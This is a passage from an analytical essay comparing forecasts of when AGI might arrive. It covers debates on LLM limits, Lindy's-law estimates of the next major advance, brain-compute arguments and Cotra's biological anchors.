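He then argued that newer training methods raise the limit on what a model can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in quantity. One that learns from human ratings can improve until people can no longer recognise a better answer. Reinforcement learning can exceed both limits on problems where a program can check the answer. Demski imagined a model that could draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge, which he thought would already be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen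 kept asking how any of this led to 60 percent by 2030. His complaint is reasonable, because a model could have a high limit and still take a long time to get near it.

They also disagreed about whether LLMs were creative at all. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained an LLM on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. It could sometimes write out the function's code, which had not appeared in the training data. He thought this showed a little creativity. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had merely attached a new name to something it already had. The experiment doesn't show who is right, because an LLM has seen so many functions that it may have recognised this one rather than worked it out.

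Demski worried that sceptics could keep redefining creativity as whatever AI had not yet done. When he asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen named three things LLMs probably would not do in the next few years: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought a factor of 1,000 or 3,000 might express the last point better. He puts little weight on benchmarks, since they usually consist of short tasks with clear measures of success.

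Part of Demski's test was whether anything dramatic happened by about 2030. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on training runs for much longer, and he expected this growth to slow sharply by then. If nothing dramatic had happened, he would lower his estimate of the chance of superintelligence in each later year, partly because progress would be slower and partly because he would have more reason to doubt deep learning.

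Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that a computer is no more likely to contain them by accident than a pile of steel is to be a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas, so he spreads his probability for the arrival of general intelligence over a long period. Demski answered that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen granted this, but predicting completion within a few years also requires knowing how much of the design is unfinished.

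He compared extrapolating from LLMs to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but through other technologies. The comparison supports his first claim better than his second, because someone who forecast more powerful vehicles without specifying the technology would have been right.

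Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 to about 30 percent when he tried to describe the next few years in detail. He gave it at most a 10 percent chance if training runs only got larger, even with a 568-fold increase in computation. The rest of his estimate depended on new techniques. The two major changes in training he counted were the human feedback behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. At that rate, human researchers would produce only one or two more before AI had to start speeding up the research. An intelligence explosion before 2030 would require those one or two changes to be enough, or scaling to succeed before the money ran out in about 2028.

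He thinks AI research has plenty of ideas and too few people to implement them, which is why he did not go lower. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could test many neglected ideas and combine the ones that worked, even if the AI contributed no ideas. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up the relevant research, but doubted that it would more than double the pace. He thinks most people never have the kind of idea needed, and that AI companies are mostly working on other things.

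By the end, the two agreed much more about what LLMs could do than about how difficult the missing ideas were. Demski also conceded that his view might require the models to have some creativity, because without it AI might not bring about a wave of new AI research. Neither produced much evidence about whether a lack of ideas or a lack of labour had held up past breakthroughs, although the answer could explain much of the gap between 4 percent and 30 percent.

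### Accepting only the first claim

Several people who agree with Benson-Tilsen about LLMs do not share his timelines. Ruthenis is the clearest example. In *A Bear Case*, he did not expect any known way of improving LLMs to produce AGI, but he thought that few fundamental insights were missing and guessed that finding them would take 5 to 15 years, which is close to Sutskever's range.

This combination seems to be common inside the industry. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who noticed that people working on AI believe AGI needs several new discoveries but expect them to come, judging by the past rate. He also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that chip density grew exponentially for 60 years because engineers found new methods whenever the old ones reached their limits. Such precedents support short timelines only if the missing discoveries are about as hard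 as the ones the field makes regularly, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that they are.

A post quoted in *Interesting tweet* describes LLMs as machines for memorisation and interpolation that can't make scientific discoveries, but says AGI in 2026 is still more likely than not. The reasoning is that the next generation of models will automate so much research that AGI will follow within six months. A model with those limits could still write code and run experiments, but people would have to make the discoveries, and six months is very little time for that.

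Chollet and Byrnes think that AGI needs a different method from LLMs, but they don't treat the limits of LLMs as proof that AGI is far off either. Both take seriously the possibility that someone will find such a method soon.

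## The case that a new method could arrive soon

People who think LLMs will never become AGI still have to estimate how long it will take to find something better. Scott Alexander does this in his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using little more than the dates of past advances. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) starts from the human brain instead and expects the next method in "probably 5 to 25 years". Neither argument depends on current models being general.

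### Alexander's calculation

Alexander first asks how much an AGI would have in common with today's chatbots. He lists the advances that led to them: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He treats this history as a family tree in which all current chatbots share a recent ancestor, but AGI might belong to a branch that split off before the transformer, or even before deep learning.

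Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He reads LeCun as rejecting LLMs but not deep learning, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. In an earlier reply to Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answers the title's question "Probably so". Alexander therefore considers both a missing advance as big as the transformer and one as big as deep learning.

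To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no fixed lifespan. A book that has been in print for forty years will probably stay in print for about another forty. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years, and the next one as big as deep learning about sixteen.

As a formula, if the last such advance came a years ago, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

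P = t / (a + t).

One way to derive this is to assume that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a years have passed since the last advance, the next one comes within t years when the whole gap lasts at most a + t years, which means that the fraction passed is at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t).

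For an advance the size of the transformer, a is 9, so the chance of one arriving is 3/12, or 25 percent, within three years and 10/19, or 53 percent, within ten. For one the size of deep learning, a is 16, and the chance is 25 percent within about five years and 38 percent within ten. The distribution has a long tail, so even an advance the size of the transformer has a one in ten chance of taking more than 81 years.

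| Last advance of the size needed | Years ago (a) | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 14% |

Alexander uses only the two middle rows. He concludes that even people who insist that an advance of that size is needed should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next three to five years, which is about when believers in LLMs expect AGI. The outer rows apply the same formula to other dates on his list. They show that the result depends mostly on how big the missing advance is, which the law can't be used to estimate.

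### How far to trust Lindy's law

The formula is exact only if the gaps between advances follow a type of Pareto distribution. Nobody has shown that they do, and Alexander's list contains too few gaps to test it. The list does include one very long gap, from 1967 to 2010. Someone who used the formula in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have given the next big advance a 53 percent chance of arriving by 1986. It arrived in 2010. The formula gave a 21 percent chance of a wait until 2010 or later, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show that the formula rules out little.

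Under the Lindy rule, the forecast wait also gets longer as time passes without an advance. If nothing as big as the transformer appears by 2031, the transformer will be 14 years old, and the chance of such an advance within the next ten years will have fallen from 53 to 42 percent. This seems right for someone who knows only the date of the last advance. People who know more about the field should be able to make a better forecast, which could be higher or lower.

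Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter than the law implies. One objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new method should be harder to find than the last. He answers that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that in practice the two effects roughly cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI may soon help with the research. This answer depends on the growth continuing. If LLMs disappointed investors and money left the field, fewer people would be looking for ideas that were still getting harder to find.

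Another objection is that a new method would need years of development before it did anything impressive, since ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that companies spent most of those five years scaling up, and that they now have the computing power. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

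His reply matters a great deal for a ten-year forecast. If development takes no time, the chance of a transformer-sized advance within the decade is 53 percent. If development takes five years, as it did for ChatGPT, someone has to find the method in the first five years, which has a 36 percent chance (5/14). With two years of development, the chance is 47 percent.

### What happens if LLMs stop improving

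Alexander also has a broader argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. New methods have tended to take over when an old one could no longer turn more computing power into better results. LLMs still improve with more computing power, so leading laboratories have no reason to risk much on anything else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the alternatives they already know about. Progress would then continue from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate. On this view, the best way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate from LLM progress, even if LLMs never reach AGI.

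This is the boldest part of the essay and has the least support. A trend can survive a change of method, as the growth in chip density did for decades, but only if a replacement is ready. After 1967, by contrast, AI researchers with a disappointing method went decades without finding one that scaled. Researchers now have large data centres and thousands of colleagues with proposals to test, which those in the 1970s did not. But expecting a few months' delay assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough, and no one can check that without trying them at scale.

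This argument is also in some tension with the Lindy calculation. If the richest laboratories aren't seriously looking for a replacement, researchers have done less searching in the nine years since the transformer than it appears. The chance of success per year could then rise sharply once the laboratories start looking. It could also fall if progress stalls and investors stop funding the search.

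### Wentworth's estimate from 2022

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth estimated in 2022 that deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance away from human-level AGI. The best models of the previous two or three years were far better than anything before transformers, and he intuitively expected that a system better than those models by as much again would be at least human-level. He didn't think a new method would reach that level immediately, since transformers had also taken two or three years to become impressive.

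Wentworth described AI research as a series of waves of enthusiasm. In each wave, people make grand claims for a method that turns out to be unreliable, interest fades, and a new method eventually starts the next wave. Each cycle usually took 10 to 15 years. The transformer appeared about five years into the deep learning wave, before interest had faded. Another five years had passed by 2022, so by simple extrapolation, the next advance was due.

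Wentworth put the probability of AGI within about five years at 20 to 30 percent. Lindy's law would imply a 50 percent chance of the next transformer-sized advance over the same period. He was more cautious partly because he expected this advance to be considerably harder than the transformer, for technical reasons he kept private to avoid helping anyone make it. He also pointed out that the transformer's early arrival was a single data point. If another year or two passed without a comparable advance, he said, he would expect a much longer wait.

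Almost four years have passed, and nothing since 2017 on Alexander's list is as big as the transformer, so by Wentworth's rule the forecast should have lengthened. But LLMs have improved enormously since 2022 through human feedback, reinforcement learning and scaling. If one transformer-sized advance would have been enough to get from the models of 2022 to AGI, a smaller one might be enough now. That only follows if the recent progress has been toward AGI, which Byrnes doubts.

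### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes does not believe LLMs will ever scale to superintelligence, by which he means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. His example is starting a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. People do this, so some algorithm can. He expects LLMs never will, however much developers add to them, but he does not argue for this in the essay.

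Byrnes argues that a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the outer part of the human brain, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex runs more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the design of the human brain. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack.

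It's open to dispute how uniform the cortex is, but it's hard to deny his fallback argument that the whole brain works and that its design must be compact enough to inherit. This is good evidence that AGI is possible with something other than an LLM, but not that anyone will find the algorithm soon. People could always see from birds that flight was possible, and they still took a very long time to build an aeroplane.

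A common objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that such profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, whose proof could be long and intricate or short and merely hard to find. The algorithm behind intelligence could likewise be simple and still take a long time to discover.

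This is a fair answer to people who doubt that the algorithm exists, but it weakens the case for finding it soon, because the Riemann hypothesis has remained unproven since 1859. Byrnes accepts this point, and refers to the same discussion when he explains why he can't rule out a wait until 2050.

### The evidence on speed

Byrnes wrote in June 2025, so his range runs from about 2030 to 2050. He doesn't say how likely each part of the range is, but if his probability were spread evenly across it, a quarter would fall within ten years of the essay. He adds that the wait could be more than 25 years, and he is sceptical of less than five because of where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving.

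He supports the early end of the range with two examples of fast progress. Deep learning was still a backwater in 2012, so its entire rise took 13 years. By his account, LLMs did not exist in 2018, and GPT-4 came out five years later. That is a slight exaggeration, since the transformer dates from 2017 and OpenAI published the first GPT paper in 2018, but it doesn't affect his argument.

Both examples are methods that succeeded, and both are timed from when the method began to work rather than from when people began looking for it. They are therefore evidence about how long a good method takes to develop once someone has it, but a forecast also has to include the time it takes to find one. Besides, Byrnes doesn't think that LLMs are on the way to AGI, so on his view the example of LLMs shows very fast progress towards something else. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI between 2027 and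 2032 would have to say that getting from the first paper to AGI takes 9 to 14 years.

Byrnes thinks a new method could develop faster than LLMs did, because LLMs faced obstacles that their successor won't. Companies had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts in machine learning, in special-purpose chips and in splitting a calculation across many processors. The data centres and experts will still be there if LLMs fail, as will investors who are used to spending very large sums on training a single model.

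Software is a harder case. Sceptics of this argument point out that programmers tuned much of today's software for deep learning, and that a different method would probably run into different bottlenecks. That is true of programs specifically for training neural networks, but other tools are more general. In the early 2010s, companies developed ways to store large amounts of data and run one job across many machines. Nobody designed these for LLMs, but they later helped people build LLMs. Some researchers already use JAX, a library popular in deep learning, for calculations that don't involve neural networks.

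How much carries over depends on how different the new method is. If it still trained large neural networks, as LeCun's would, nearly everything would be useful. A brain-like algorithm might suit current chips less well, although Byrnes expects it to run in parallel easily enough to finish training in a couple of weeks. In one online exchange, a skeptic agreed that the rapid growth of deep learning after 2012 was good evidence for this argument. The skeptic now took short timelines with a new method seriously, but still thought them much less likely than either short timelines with current methods or long timelines with a new one.

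### From a working idea to AGI

Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. He argues that LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, but that this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, so little work would remain once it matched a person. If its developers got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which should make much more sense once someone understands the brain in outline.

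A reader who replied at length to the essay found this unconvincing. LLMs also have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of work to reach their present level. The reader expects early versions of a new method to be crude and inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and developers would probably also combine them with LLMs or train them to imitate people. Computers also took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. The reader estimated that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human.

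The reader's argument seems stronger. Byrnes argues mainly that he can't see what would slow things down, and inefficient early versions plausibly could. The effect on the date of AGI could go either way, though. A slow final stage would add years, but if crude versions work at all on a large enough computer, existing data centres could make them useful well before anyone finds the efficient version, and people would see them coming.

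### The next advance may not be the right one

Alexander's figures are for the next advance of a certain size, which may not address what LLMs lack. It could make models much cheaper to run, or much better at controlling robots, without making them better at originating ideas. If, purely for illustration, the next transformer-sized advance has a one in three chance of supplying what LLMs lack, then the chance that it arrives within ten years and does so is about 18 percent, compared with 53 percent for it arriving at all in that time.

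That figure is slightly too low, because a second advance might arrive within the ten years and be the right one. Lindy's law on its own doesn't cover the waits between later advances, since it estimates the remaining wait from how long the wait has already lasted. A simple substitute is to assume that advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, with an even chance of at least one in any nine years. If each has a one in three chance of being the right one, the chance that the right one arrives within ten years is about 23 percent.

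AGI might also need several advances. At the same constant rate, the chance of at least one transformer-sized advance in ten years is 54 percent, of at least two 18 percent, and of at least three 4 percent. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks general intelligence needs several missing ideas, could therefore accept Alexander's estimate of how often big advances happen and still have long timelines. He and Byrnes disagree mostly about how many ideas are needed, since Byrnes thinks a single core idea would lead to most of the others.

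Alexander can reply that these calculations count only big, separate discoveries. Researchers working on several gaps at once could fill some of them with smaller improvements, which arrive much more often. And if everyone can see that models fail to learn on the job, a large share of the research effort will go into that problem, which makes the next advance more likely to be relevant. Effort doesn't guarantee success, but one in three may be too pessimistic for a problem the whole field is trying to solve.

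Neuroscience is the precedent that counts most against Byrnes. People have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. He says himself that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. If the search began in the 1950s, Lindy's law gives it only about a one in eight chance of succeeding in the next ten years.

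Byrnes can answer that most of those decades are a poor guide, because neuroscientists were mostly not trying to build AI, and AI researchers don't need to understand the brain in detail to find a similar algorithm. Another argument is that for most of that time nobody had enough computing power to test a theory properly. But Byrnes can't use that argument, because he thinks a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. If he is right, thousands of people have had the necessary hardware on their desks for years, and their failure so far is stronger evidence against a quick discovery. People who think AGI needs far more computation can more easily explain why it hasn't happened yet.

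### Who holds this view, and who is paying for it

Only a few prominent researchers clearly expect both a new method and AGI within about ten years. LeCun is more certain than almost anyone that a new method is needed. In Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a French report of a lecture he gave in September, he calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA system builds an internal description of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. It is called a "world model" because it is meant to learn how the physical world works and what will happen next.

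LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). But in 2024 he estimated that human-level AI would take at least another decade, so he isn't an example of someone with short timelines.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his view in December 2025 that it could still be five to ten years away. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously, so his private estimate may have moved less than his public one.

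He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test". According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the goal. Both versions would test for the kind of originality that Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs lack.

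It's less clear whether Hassabis expects a new method. In an April 2026 interview, he said researchers still have to solve problems including continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. He might think they can do this by improving LLMs. His dates for AGI suggest so. By Lindy's law, a transformer-sized advance has only a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, and it would then have to lead to AGI almost immediately to meet those dates.

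Sutskever fits the description best. His range is 5 to 20 years from late 2025, so like Byrnes's it starts around 2030 and runs well past ten years. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Omni's *Nvidia satsar 50 miljarder på AI-startup med ny teknik* puts the investment in the company by Nvidia, the chip maker, at nearly 50 billion Swedish kronor. It also quotes Sutskever as saying that his team is climbing a new mountain, beyond language models such as ChatGPT.

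Outsiders can't yet tell what that means. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an August article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the company had published no research in its first two years. It also describes rumours that the company's first model was about to appear, and that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The person who passed on the second rumour called it unverified and didn't name the laboratory.

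Investors can profit from a bet that will probably fail if the possible return is large enough, so these sums are weak evidence about when a new method will arrive. They are also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on LLMs. But well-funded teams are already looking for a replacement while LLMs are still improving. Alexander expected the leading laboratories to put off that search until LLMs stalled. If LLMs do stall, an early start would shorten the delay.

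## The case from cheap computing power

Alexander and Byrnes both try to estimate how long it will take someone to have the right idea. Another argument for short timelines is that cheaper computation lets more people test their ideas. A human brain gets from birth to adult intelligence with a limited amount of computation, so some learning method can presumably do the same. While that much computation was too expensive, hardly anyone could test a candidate method at full scale. Once it is cheap, thousands of people can, and one of them may find a method that works, whether or not it resembles a transformer.

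A commenter on Byrnes's essay made this argument in 2025, replying to the sceptic who thought only the success of LLMs could justify short timelines. The commenter estimated that a human lifetime amounts to roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years.

### Lifetime compute

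Lifetime compute is the brain's speed multiplied by the time a person takes to grow up. People often take the speed from Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He prefers to estimate it by counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain's speed is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

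Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. Growing up takes somewhat less than 10⁹ seconds, which is about 32 years, but the round number is close enough:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

The commenter's figure is about a third of this, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the brain. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The forum post that put the probability of AGI by 2032 at less than 0.1 percent used 10¹⁸. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* reports that Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimated 10²¹ and thought this put the brain's algorithms out of reach for the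 century. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

These estimates lead to very different prices. The table applies the commenter's two prices to each of them.

| Brain's operations per second | Lifetime compute | One run in 2025 | One run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low) | 10²² | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, central) | 10²⁴ | $700,000 | $100,000 |
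| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high) | 10²⁶ | $70 million | $10 million |
| 10¹⁸ (forum post) | 10²⁷ | $700 million | $100 million |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | $700 billion | $100 billion |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, a thousand runs would have cost about $700 million in 2025, which is little compared with what companies spend on LLMs. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand runs would cost $100 billion even in 2030, and nobody would spend that on unproven ideas. The argument therefore works only if the brain is no faster than about the middle of Carlsmith's range.

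### Cotra's biological anchors

The comparison with a lifetime is one part of a larger forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Carlsmith's work. She set out to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable to train. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier guide to her report, explains the method. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain uses, and from that how much it would take to train a comparable neural network with the methods of 2020. She then adjusted for better algorithms and worked out when someone could pay for the training run. She assumed a machine would need 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than nature's.

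Cotra had no direct way to know how much training a machine would need, so she took several biological quantities as "anchors" and averaged over them. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all nervous systems have performed in the history of animal life. Cotra estimated that total by multiplying about 10²⁵ operations per second by 10¹⁶ seconds, or a few hundred million years, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. Alexander gives a figure of 10⁴⁵ in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his reassessment of the report. Even the lower figure is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the lifetime anchor.

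The gap is so large because a newborn already has a learning method, which evolution took all that time to find. Lifetime compute is roughly the amount needed to run a good method, while the evolution anchor is roughly the amount needed to find one by blind search. Researchers don't have the method yet, but they don't search blindly, so the compute they need probably lies between the two.

The choice of anchor moves the date by decades. GPT-4's training run, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the largest runs have already passed the 10²⁴ anchor. If effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's assumptions imply, they would pass 10⁴¹ around 2050. At a more recent estimate of 10.7-fold a year, they would pass it around 2037, although few people expect such fast growth to last beyond about 2030.

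In the 2025 exchange, the sceptic asked why anyone should expect the answer to be closer to one lifetime than to evolution on a logarithmic scale. The commenter gave both some weight but favoured the lifetime, because evolution seems "insanely inefficient". The sceptic replied that evolution also had far more data. This seems fair, since a child's genes contain the results of a very long selection process that the lifetime figure leaves out.

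The evolution anchor also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate an environment for the animals to evolve in. A participant in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* thought this might take about ten billion graphics cards, one for each human-sized creature, but that shortcuts could plausibly cut the computing power needed for the whole simulation by a factor of a million. A reduction that large would bring the date forward by about 6 years at the faster growth rate and 11 at Cotra's.

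Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight and the evolution anchor 10 percent. She gave most of the rest to anchors based on how much data neural networks of the time needed, and those anchors assume something like present training methods. The argument from cheap experiments therefore relies on a part of her report that she thought unlikely to be right. The commenter pointed out that most of the probability Cotra attached to the lifetime anchor falls within the next ten years, but didn't think these reasons alone justified more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI in that time.

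### Birds and planes

Researchers don't understand how the brain learns, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that they may not need to if they have enough computation. He compared brains to birds. A bird's wing is intricate, and in 1900 nobody fully understood how birds soar and steer. The first aeroplanes had rigid wings and propellers and wasted power that a bird would have saved, but they flew because petrol engines had become powerful enough for their weight. Kokotajlo thinks AI developers may likewise be able to use extra computation to make up for a crude understanding of intelligence. If so, not understanding the brain is a poor reason to expect long AI timelines.

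Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, takes the same idea to its extreme. He thinks that if researchers had physically impossible chips that performed 10⁵⁰ operations per second, they would very likely build AGI within two years. He gives perhaps a 90 percent chance that the algorithms of 2023 would be enough. For example, someone could train an enormous model to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every game ever made. Brute force could plausibly replace understanding in this case, but we can infer little from it about a budget of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷, because 10⁵⁰ is so far beyond what anyone can build.

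The history of flight also fits the brute-force reading imperfectly. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's aeroplane, with an engine of about 52 horsepower, crashed on launch. The Wright brothers flew nine days later with about 12 horsepower. They had spent years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests and learned how to control an aircraft in the air. Light engines made their success possible, but the brothers also needed a better design. The example suggests that inventors solve a problem soon after several of them have the necessary hardware. It is weaker evidence that hardware can replace the solution.

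### What GPT-4 shows

If a lifetime's worth of computation were all that AGI needed, it should exist by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times the round figure for lifetime compute and nearly 70 times the commenter's figure. Companies have trained many large models since, and people still disagree about whether any of them is general.

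This rules out the simplest version of the argument, but it is weaker evidence about other methods, because all of those runs used much the same method. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on one run can't risk it on an eccentric idea, so it scales up something that has already worked. If a run cost $30,000, a researcher could try the eccentric idea, change it if it failed, and try again. Deep learning became famous this way in 2012, when a few researchers trained an image-recognition network on two gaming graphics cards.

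The cost of experiments also helps explain why nobody has found such a method yet. If AGI needs 10²⁴ operations, then until recently hardly anyone outside large companies could have afforded more than one or two attempts.

Still, thousands of experiments are a small search compared with evolution. A thousand runs of 10²⁴ operations add up to 10²⁷, and a million runs to 10³⁰, which is 100 billion times less than the evolution anchor. The researchers would need to search far more efficiently than natural selection did. They can reason about why a design failed, and they can copy from the brain and from LLMs, so they probably have a large advantage, but nobody knows whether it is large enough.

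Researchers could find the brain's algorithm more easily if partly correct methods performed noticeably better than wrong ones. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that they should, because evolution improves designs through small changes, so the algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found a few of these would then see progress and know to continue. Another reader replied that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. If the brain's algorithm is similar, a thousand failed experiments might give no hint that one was nearly right.

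### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejected Cotra's whole approach in 2021. He argued that a machine would not work the way a brain does, so the amount of computation a brain uses doesn't predict how much the machine will need. Nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts just because a brain runs on about that much power. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison with the brain's computing power to project human-level AI for around 2010. Computers reached roughly the power he had in mind, but human-level AI did not follow.

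*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 reassessment, defends Yudkowsky's point. Multiplying five rough guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives an answer off by a factor of less than five, because the errors partly cancel. This doesn't work if one of the guesses has no connection to the quantity being estimated. Nematode worms account for over 90 percent of the evolution anchor, although their nervous systems had nothing to do with how human intelligence evolved. Alexander replies in effect that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the date. His critic compares this to trusting an economist whose high forecast assumes that aliens will share their technology and whose low forecast assumes the Second Coming.

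The worms are a problem for the evolution anchor but not for the lifetime one. Yudkowsky's more general objection applies to both, but it weakens the case for a precise date more than the claim that AGI is affordable. If Carlsmith is roughly right about the brain, at least one method can produce human intelligence with about 10²⁴ operations after birth. A different method could need much more or much less. We can't infer from the brain how long it will take to find either method.

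### The 2026 reassessment

Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asks why the original date now looks so late, although he thinks she was right about so much else. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with data from Epoch. Crox found that Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast hardware prices would fall. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient a year, when the true figure was about 200 percent.

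Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image-recognition programs. It found that by 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match the best result from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something that nobody has built yet. She said she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones like image recognition.

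Because of that mistake and some smaller ones, she estimated that effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Tom Davidson's later version of the model allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave a median date of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into it, the date moved to 2030.

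Yudkowsky had expected AGI before the 2050s because he thought either deep learning would succeed sooner or someone would find a new method first. Alexander thinks this reasoning was sound, but that progress so far has come from deep learning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering, as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It points out that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter there disagreed, arguing that extra computation while answering gave the field about two years of progress almost free, but that it soon costs more than hiring a person and so can't keep growing for long.

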